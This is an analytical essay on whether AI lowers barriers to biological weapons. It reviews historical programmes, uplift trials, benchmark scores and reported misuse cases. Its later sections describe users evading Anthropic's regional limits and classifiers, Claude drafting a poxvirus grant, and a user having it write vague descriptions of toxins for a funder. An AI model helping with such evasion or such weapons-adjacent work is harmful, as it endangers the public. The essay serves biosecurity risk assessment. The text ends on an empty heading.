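It is hard to generalise from Breivik, because he is famous for having succeeded and nobody knows how many people with similar plans gave up or failed. His project was also chemical, and Aum's record suggests that biological weapons demand more hands-on skill than chemical ones. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) warns against drawing too sharp a line between the two. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought that all science depends on it, and Collins finds it even in the use of a bread machine. If they are right, Breivik's project also required tacit knowledge, and the dispute is about how much more of it biology requires.

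The test of the three models has a different weakness. Two experts judged the guidance accurate, but no novice tried to follow it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, quoted in *Bio hazards*, replies that people who need a model's help cannot recognise its bad advice. An expert reading the same answers would quietly correct for small errors and gaps.

Experiments with novices have so far produced mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found gains on computer-based tasks large enough to suggest that models are lowering the expertise barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found a much less clear benefit in a physical laboratory, and suggests that some skills are learned better from demonstration than from text. Its participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. This supports the claim that text is not enough,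 but it also counts against the stronger claim that such skills require an in-person teacher.

Sceptics can point to earlier alarms. Marris and colleagues quote an article that described synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls similar predictions about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and says that scientists were still learning to use it properly ten years later. She argues that new tools create new problems, which take expertise to solve. This is a good argument about laboratory equipment, but it applies less well to a language model, because a user can ask the model about the new problem too, though the answer may be wrong.

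When she was asked in the podcast about a machine that could look at cells and detect whether they were healthy, she doubted that technology could capture such a skill without a human somewhere in the process. That prediction about machines could quickly become outdated, but her account of how organisations fail is more likely to last.

Brent and McKelvey say much less about organisations. Their main example, Breivik, worked alone, so he had no informers to fear and no rivalries to manage. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks one person could not have all the expertise a biological project needs, and a team brings back the problems of secrecy and trust. A model that could stand in for several missing specialists would ease both the lack of expertise and the need for a team. Hymans wrote in 2016 that a lone terrorist making such a weapon in a basement was "a complete Hollywood fantasy". That was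 a fair reading of the record, but he assumed that expertise had to come from people.

### Why states mostly gave the weapons up

Some biological weapons programmes ended for reasons other than technical difficulty. The United States, for example, had working munitions in storage when it stopped. Nuclear weapons made biological ones look unnecessary to Washington and London, but having nuclear weapons does not reliably end a state's interest in biological ones; the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its biological programme.

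The law and moral revulsion probably mattered too, though their effect is hard to isolate. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif write in Bertherat and colleagues' collection that most countries with past programmes had abandoned them by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty therefore confirmed many of these decisions rather than causing them, though it may have stopped governments from restarting. Michelle Bentley, in the same collection, thinks policymakers have neglected the taboo against these weapons and should build it into formal rules. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the treaty also made programmes work badly by forcing them to operate in secret. That secrecy also made the Soviet programme harder to find, which left other governments ignorant of it for years.

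Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane list several reasons why a state might still want biological weapons. Its leaders may suspect that a rival has them, hope to carry out an attack they can deny, or want a deterrent cheaper than a nuclear one. Large bureaucracies can also push such work forward without a decision at the top, much as the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov seems to have done in Moscow when he sought military money for his science. Paxton admits that specialists lack a well-founded understanding of why states pursue these weapons or forgo them, so nobody can say with confidence how many governments would change their minds if the work became easier.

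### Denying access and changing incentives

Yassif and her co-authors propose stopping non-state groups by denying them the means to make biological weapons, and stopping states by ensuring that a weapons programme would hurt them and gain them little. For states, they recommend more openness about biological work, a better ability to trace an attack to its source, and penalties for violators. Other contributors to Bertherat and colleagues' collection see limits to each of these measures. Openness is necessary but not sufficient, and Amanda Moodie Muldowney warns that punishing a violator also hurts the victim and other countries.

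They argue that penalties would not work on groups with apocalyptic aims. They cite an estimate that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, and assume that some would use biology to cause a catastrophe if they could. But very few groups are known to have tried, so the number of apocalyptic groups is a poor guide to the number of likely attackers.

Many groups also have practical reasons to choose other weapons. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, Philip Egert asks why the Islamic State would spend years on a weapon that might not work when explosives offered quick results and a video to post online. The dozen plots in Binder's database that switched to conventional weapons fit his argument. Better tools would change this choice only if they made a biological attack look quick and reliable, not just possible.

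Denial can also mean persuading attackers that they would fail. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND proposed. They combine controls on information and materials with detection of misuse, and treat public health preparedness as a deterrent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing in Bertherat and colleagues' collection, argues however that defences against biological attack are generally weak, and that relying on them to deter attackers could encourage attacks instead. She would rather publicise how much effort the weapons have taken and how little they have achieved. Both messages could be useful, but hers does not depend on strong defences, which may not exist.

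Montgomery suggested going further and letting would-be attackers waste their time. She rejected this because American intelligence has a poor record of judging such programmes, and because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". Those reasons also limit how much reassurance her own case studies can offer.

### Are pandemic agents useless to states?

Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that pandemic agents are useless to states for either attack or deterrence. They offer this argument as a way to discourage governments from working on such agents. A government that accepts it has a selfish reason to avoid the work, so no inspections are needed.

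The claim about deterrence is open to challenge, because nuclear strategy has long relied on threats that would be disastrous to carry out. A good reply is that a state has to hide a biological weapon because the Biological Weapons Convention bans it, and a weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone.

A more serious objection is that the Soviet Union prepared smallpox, a contagious disease, as a weapon, so at least one government believed such a weapon could be useful. Smallpox is an imperfect comparison with an engineered pathogen because it was a natural disease with an existing vaccine. Still, Soviet planners may have acted on a mistaken belief. Curran and Eyal could be entirely right about a state's real interests and still fail to predict what a badly advised or desperate government would do.

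### The barriers AI could lower

Knowledge and planning are the barriers AI is most likely to lower, and it can also help with software that once required a specialist. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate biological design tools, though this is some way from producing a useful design. The strategy of Yassif and her co-authors relies partly on denying groups expertise. If AI makes expertise easier to get, the strategy has to depend more on denying them materials and equipment.

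AI does much less to help attackers obtain pathogens and laboratories than to help them acquire knowledge. A chatbot cannot provide either, and sellers and governments can still decide who gets them. Automated laboratories could eventually change this. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that robotics might reduce the competence an attacker needs, which would make a lack of hands-on skill less of an obstacle, as well as a lack of book knowledge. The owners of such laboratories would then have an important role in preventing attacks.

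AI could make a plot easier or harder to keep secret. Someone who asks a model for advice needs to confide in fewer people who might talk to the police, but may also leave records that a company can review. Group discipline is harder for software to provide. Aum's leaders ignored bad news and kept using products that had failed their own tests, so better advice would not have helped them.

Models probably have little direct influence on who wants to kill large numbers of people, but public discussion of AI might influence them. Ayman al-Zawahiri took up biological weapons because his enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If people now hear that AI has made them easy, more may try, even if the claim is false and nearly all of them fail. Second Thoughts also raises the possibility that economic upheaval could leave more people angry enough to be interested.

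### What evidence would settle the dispute

Harmless experiments could test both sides' predictions. If Brent and McKelvey are right, novices with a good model should be able to finish long, unfamiliar laboratory projects and recover from failures with its help. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, they should do well on written tasks but get stuck in the laboratory, often without knowing why. Short tasks cannot distinguish well between these predictions, because her argument is about skills that take months or years to learn. Trials would also need to include people with some training, whom both sides consider more capable than beginners.

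Results depend on the models tested as much as on the participants. Brent and McKelvey questioned models from 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. A good result with these older models would be hard to dismiss, but a poor one is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Trials of individuals would still not test the organisational theory. Researchers could test it by studying whether small teams using AI in ordinary biology need fewer specialists, and whether those teams keep their skills when members leave. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticises the lack of a detailed model connecting access to information with the chance of actual harm, and these team studies could supply part of one.

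The most useful evidence on why efforts failed may be secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments and companies keep key information about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse. An intelligence agency that had watched a group fail would know whether it lacked skill, materials, trust or patience. Outsiders have to infer the reason from a few old cases, in which the group often lacked all four.

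## Experiments on whether AI helps novices and experts

It would be unethical to study real attempts to build a weapon, so researchers measure uplift by giving volunteers harmless tasks that stand in for parts of the work and comparing results with and without AI. The history of failed programmes suggests testing whether people can plan a project, get expert answers to specialist questions, and work successfully with living material in a laboratory. So far, AI has helped most with answering specialist questions and least with laboratory work.

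### Planning on paper

In January 2024 three RAND researchers, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, reported an exercise in which small teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month OpenAI published a test of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but these differences could be due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

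Anthropic found a much larger difference in a trial it published alongside the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored them against a detailed checklist. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, a ratio of 2.53, but every plan still contained critical failures.

Graders award points for each part of a plan, but a single bad part can make the whole project fail. A plan that handles nine of ten essential steps well might score 90 per cent and still produce nothing. The graders also judged documents, so nobody had to obtain anything, carry out a procedure or notice that it had failed. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk started with far better instructions than these volunteers could write, and it still took five years to produce its weapon.

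The ratio of 2.53 depends heavily on how hard the checklist was. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only four. If that group had scored 5 per cent on a harder checklist, the same 38-point gain would have given a ratio of more than eight. Ratios from trials with different scoring therefore cannot be ranked against one another.

### What the models know

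The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures practical knowledge of laboratory virology, especially how to work out why an experiment failed. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed the test and left out overtly hazardous material. It has 322 questions, some with images. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they choose all the true ones and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model.

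AI systems quickly overtook experts on knowledge tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert in SecureBio's tests, and GPT-5.5 became the second in April 2026. By June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* showed that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 the same month, along with Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards for general use, and released Mythos 5.1 in September.

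| Who took the test | Date of result | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | February 2026 | 5.1% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Virologists (average of 36) | 2025 | 22.1% | OpenAI |
| Novices with language models | February 2026 | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
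| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

Differences of a few points between the newest models mean little. GPT-6 Astra's score rises to 63.1 per cent if the questions it refused are counted as correct, and a software update to Anthropic's version of the test moved Mythos 5 from 56 to 59 per cent. The human scores are also less reliable than they look, because experts often answered only some of the questions. But these details are too small to explain the gap of more than 30 points between the average virologist and the best models.

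The novices in the table took part in a controlled study of computer-based biology tasks. Access to language models raised their accuracy across all tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The reported effect of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. On the VCT, novices with access to models scored higher than the average virologist.

That result is strong evidence that a beginner can now obtain expert answers to written questions, but weaker evidence about what the beginner could do with them. An expert wrote each question in the correct terms and with the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong and know which details matter before asking for help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accordingly describes the VCT as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological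 misuse capability".

AI companies have often reported too little about such tests for outsiders to check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of their reports with a published standard for describing these tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

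### Active Site's laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 participants, of whom 77 could use language models and the internet and 76 could use only the internet. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

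The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training, a short course on using language models, and a goal for each task. Nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added near the end. The models' safety filters were off, so participants could get more help than an ordinary user might.

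The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.

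Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Active Site chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. The trial is therefore evidence against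 a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

The secondary results mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but AI users also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. Nearly equal numbers had dropped out of each group, so uneven attendance is unlikely to explain this difference. But Active Site compared the groups on several tasks, and one favourable result among several could still be due to chance.

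People with language models also got further before they stopped. When Active Site divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of the DNA task, where many people got stuck. In a longer trial, the AI group might have finished more projects, or people might have kept failing at the same late step.

The team used a statistical model to combine the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure registered in advance. It still gives the best single estimate of how much those models helped those novices, which is a probable but modest benefit.

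### Where the novices got stuck

The chat records help explain why models with excellent test scores gave users so little benefit. The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but in the DNA task they often recommended the wrong materials. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

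Poor use of the models could also explain part of the result. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more prompting alone would probably not have changed the result.

The trial's results lend some support to both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because scientists usually learn it beside a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Far more people than expected failed the DNA task, which depended more on choosing correctly from written information. Hands-on skill was evidently not the only barrier, and the physical work was not always the hardest part.

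Experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had also expected AI to help more than it did. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the trial's results and each other's estimates. They thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, but it fits the historical record, in which laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

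### Results for the 2026 models

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with strong human experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The model outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and on a set of problems from unpublished laboratory methods. It also outscored them on a test of tacit knowledge, but only if its many refusals are counted as correct answers. On the fourth test, which asks what went wrong in well-known published methods, it scored between 41 and 45 per cent, below the experts' 54 per cent. OpenAI may retire two of the tests because they are becoming too easy to distinguish one model from the next. It treats the model as possibly able to help novices meaningfully, and says that laboratory trials could change that conclusion.

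Measuring whether AI helps experts requires different tests, because experts can already do much of what novices find hard. OpenAI used four tasks that involve predicting how proteins, viruses or their hosts will behave, and GPT-6 Astra scored below the company's threshold on all four. On one of them it scored 0.528, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying outside experts and calls them preliminary, so scoring below them is only rough evidence that the model could not help a specialist with design. SecureBio did find progress on practical computer work, including more success at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them.

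Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could replace specialist knowledge. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

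The result rests on only six pairs. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist pairs. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders still could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The exercises suggest that the model removed much of the specialists' advantage on this problem. They do not measure how much time it saved, because no pair worked without it and the estimate of working days is the graders' guess.

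Anthropic also ran a more direct successor to its 2025 planning trial. For Mythos 5, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high benefit at most stages, and the least in obtaining and producing an agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The teams estimated the benefit themselves, and may have overrated it after spending days with a helpful tool.

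Specialists in biology and biological defence gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of two on a scale from zero to four, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a four, the score for rare insights that only a world-leading specialist could offer. Reviewers also found that the model's first plans were too optimistic and that some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had predicted this weakness, which suggests that people with some training may gain more from these models than complete beginners.

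Given the newer results, the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies are no longer good evidence that language models add nothing to an internet search, and a model can no longer be assumed to know less about practical virology than a working virologist. But the finding that every plan contains a critical error was still true in June 2026, with a much stronger model and more expert teams.

Active Site's result is harder to apply to newer models, because the published results for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from written tests, planning exercises and computer tasks, not from novices doing lab work. Newer models probably make fewer of the errors that held people back in the DNA task, so the benefit today is more likely to be larger than 1.42 than smaller. How much larger is unknown, and we can't infer it from the increase in VCT scores from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, because o3 already scored above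 nearly all experts on that test when the novices in the trial struggled.

### What the trials leave out

Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so they did not have to find a supplier, explain an order or set up a room. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Aum Shinrikyo had to obtain its own bacteria and probably never got suitable ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that AI companies' tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks sceptics consider most important, and that answering the sceptics would probably take trials with people in real laboratories.

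Secrecy hampered the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, but neither this trial nor any other has made participants hide their work from neighbours, suppliers and police. This trial was stricter than real life in one respect, because it barred participants from asking other people for help or studying at home. A real group could do both, at some risk of discovery.

Participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and could each spend at most 156 hours in the laboratory. Five in six kept up their attendance. Unpaid plotters might give up much sooner or be far more determined. An eight-week trial is too short to show whether AI shortens the years of apprenticeship that Soviet virologists needed, or whether novices who fail for months keep going because AI can always offer another suggestion. No trial has examined whether people like Aum's leaders would accept a model's assessment that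 their product did not work.

These trials can estimate only part of the success rate among people who try to cause an epidemic. None of them can measure intent, because studying volunteers under supervision doesn't show how many people want to cause an epidemic, or whether more of them would try if the work were easier.

Larger trials with newer models would narrow some of these gaps. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment, recommends that the company expand its tests with human participants and commission independent assessments. Trials with trained scientists are needed most, because the published exercises with them involve a handful of people and often lack a comparison group without AI. To assess the risk from an insider like the probable sender of the anthrax letters, a trial would have to measure whether AI makes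 a more ambitious project feasible, which is much harder to test safely than whether a student can grow cells.

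## Suspected biological misuse of deployed AI systems

Trials with volunteers cannot show who would turn to an AI system for help with a real weapon. AI companies have better evidence because they can examine many of their users' conversations, but they have published little of it. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which covers seven kinds of abuse, including hacking and dating scams. Its biology chapter presents five cases of scientists who used Claude for research that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence about its own service before.

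### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries involved. It says the users had bypassed its regional restrictions on Claude. In the last two cases, it banned the accounts for violating those restrictions, so the bans alone do not show that the users were working on weapons.

| Institution | Field | What Anthropic's safeguards did | Help from Claude, by Anthropic's account |
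|---|---|---|---|
| Military research institute | A mosquito-borne virus | Blocked a grant application; did not stop later editing | Editorial help |
| Research group with credible credentials | Bird flu | Blocked such work on stronger models but not on weaker ones | Limited, mainly clerical |
| State-associated disease laboratory | Poxviruses | Allowed it | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
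| State-supported research programme | Animal venoms | Allowed nearly all of it | Computational research; no estimate of the benefit |
| National public research programme | Toxins | Allowed nearly all of it | Computational research and progress reports; no estimate of the benefit |

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous biology, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities and other AI companies. It concludes that its classifiers "robustly guard" this kind of content. That description is fair for the original requests, but the operator of the service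 through which the researchers reached Claude returned within days, and Claude later helped edit material from the same research.

In the bird flu case, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical", but this seems to be an understatement, because it also says that Claude helped plan the study and interpret results. The research was at a very early stage, and Anthropic thinks its stronger models would have helped much more.

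Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, wrote the poxvirus application. The classifier let the request through because the application explicitly dealt with weakening a virus. The physician and journalist Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the project as an attempt to make poxviruses better at escaping immune defences. Anthropic's own account is more ambiguous, stating that the knowledge would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one.

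The two toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, and Anthropic says the classifier was designed not to block such work. It is meant to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to describe some toxins and viral proteins vaguely in reports to the programme that funded the work.

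### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic says the cases show that "state actors of concern" are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. It says they do not show that a biological threat aided by Claude is close at hand, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the military institute's research into a weapon.

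Press reports were often less careful. Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". Several headlines said that the company had "blocked" the efforts, although its classifier allowed most of the work in three of the five cases.

Two outside specialists who read the report before publication also made stronger claims than the company. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to make harmful pathogens. Weber argued that Russia, China and North Korea are still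 developing banned weapons. In its 2025 findings, the US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of this but lists China only as a concern. A government's record also cannot establish what a particular scientist was doing.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with "notable dual-use potential". Gounder points out that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had this potential.

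Anthropic arrived at the figure of 35 by starting from a set of institutions and counting whatever science it found there. The figure therefore doesn't count attempted weapons or measure suspicious behaviour, and it can't supply the attempt rate that a risk model needs. A similar search of American and European universities would also turn up people who study dangerous viruses and toxins. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the institutions in the sweep do an unusual amount of such work. The five published cases are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones.

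### The comparison with Biopreparat

Anthropic warns that a sophisticated weapons developer would make each request look innocent, and that the scientists making the requests might not know what their work was for. Its historical example is Biopreparat, a Soviet network where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who said scientists learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

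Other former Soviet scientists described the same secrecy, so the history does not depend on Alibek's account alone. The history supports the narrow conclusion that a scientist's sincere belief in a project's peaceful purpose does not rule out a military one.

Evading the regional limits to do research that looks peaceful does not make a military purpose likely. A disguised weapons programme and a real vaccine programme would both look peaceful, so that appearance hardly helps to tell them apart. The evasion is better evidence, but still weak. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 100 peaceful-looking projects belongs to a secret weapons programme, and that 90 per cent of those evade the limits, as do 60 per cent of the innocent ones. A project that evades the limits would then have a 1.5 per cent chance of belonging to a weapons programme, up from 1 per cent.

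The case against Biopreparat rested on defectors, site visits and an official admission, not on how its research looked. No comparable evidence is public for any of Anthropic's five cases. The comparison with Biopreparat could also mislead, as Curveball's story of mobile weapons plants in Iraq did. If innocent-looking work is treated as a sign of good concealment, no amount of it can clear a laboratory.

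Biopreparat's managers kept foreigners out, whereas these scientists described their projects to an American company that opposes their governments' access to its products. A well-run secret programme would presumably forbid this. Anthropic does say that researchers disclose secrets inadvertently, and it might argue that scientists who have not been told they are part of a weapons programme have no reason to be discreet. But most scientists outside weapons programmes would be just as open about their work.

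### Objections from outside

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the published information is not enough to determine "what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know what the researchers had published before, who funded them, what else their institutions did, and whether other evidence suggested that their country had an active programme. Anthropic has some of this information but withheld it, partly because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. That is a decent reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's judgement.

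Koblentz also found little suspicious in the research topics themselves. All the pathogens occur naturally somewhere in the world and make people ill there, and armies, including the American military, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. He said that hidden access to Claude might be a sign of secrecy, but it might just mean that ambitious scientists wanted the best tools. Another specialist, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

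According to NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in every case that the researchers had links to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately hidden who and where they were, or both. These are reasons to investigate, but they concern affiliation and access, and a laboratory doing only vaccine research could meet both criteria.

In the venom case, Anthropic also relied on international compliance assessments that had already raised concerns about similar toxin research and the use of AI in that location. An analyst who later cites the case as confirmation of those assessments would count some of the same evidence twice.

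Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret the biology cases in its report. In the same report, it accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities without permission. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). China's foreign ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering". That exchange was about the essay, not the biology cases, but evidence that scientists in blocked countries are dangerous users would strengthen the argument for restrictions that also hold back Anthropic's rivals.

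Anthropic also disclosed that banned users had returned, that its models had helped with work it considers worrying, and that its main safeguard was not built to catch most of that work. A company concerned only with its image would have left these things out. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases. He was more troubled that all of this was voluntary, because no US policy requires anyone to test advanced models for biological risks.

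Some critics had objected to Anthropic's approach before the cases appeared. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a blog post from June 2026, argued that restrictions on biology should depend on "actual empirical data and careful study", not on an imagined catastrophe. It added that restrictions would delay access to advanced AI by less than a year, because Chinese models exist. The September cases partly answer the first point because they record real use, but they do not show that anyone was harmed or that a weapon came closer to existing. They lend some support to the second, because Anthropic found that researchers whom Claude refused could turn to a competitor's model, though Anthropic did not say whether that model helped them.

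### Poison questions to ChatGPT

*Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and reportedly judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger.

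The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees thought high school biology students could follow some of the answers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would also block health researchers. The company had no legal duty to report the users.

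These accounts are second-hand, and they differ on the period covered, which affects any count. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder writes that they have come in since then. It is also unclear how many of the users wanted to hurt anyone, since a question about poison might come from a novelist, a worried parent or a murderer. Asking a chatbot is an even earlier stage than the threats and hoaxes that make up most of Carus's survey, and there is no public evidence of what these users did next.

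Pearl doubts that chatbots have given attackers much advantage so far. Members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles before an attack, but a good book would probably have helped them just as much.

OpenAI also publishes regular reports on misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and gives scams, hacking, political repression and covert influence campaigns as examples. It says that such users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities. The biology cases at Anthropic look similar so far, because Claude mostly sped up work the scientists already knew how to do. But working faster might help a team of virologists with a high-containment laboratory more than it helps a scammer.

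### Trained scientists and novices

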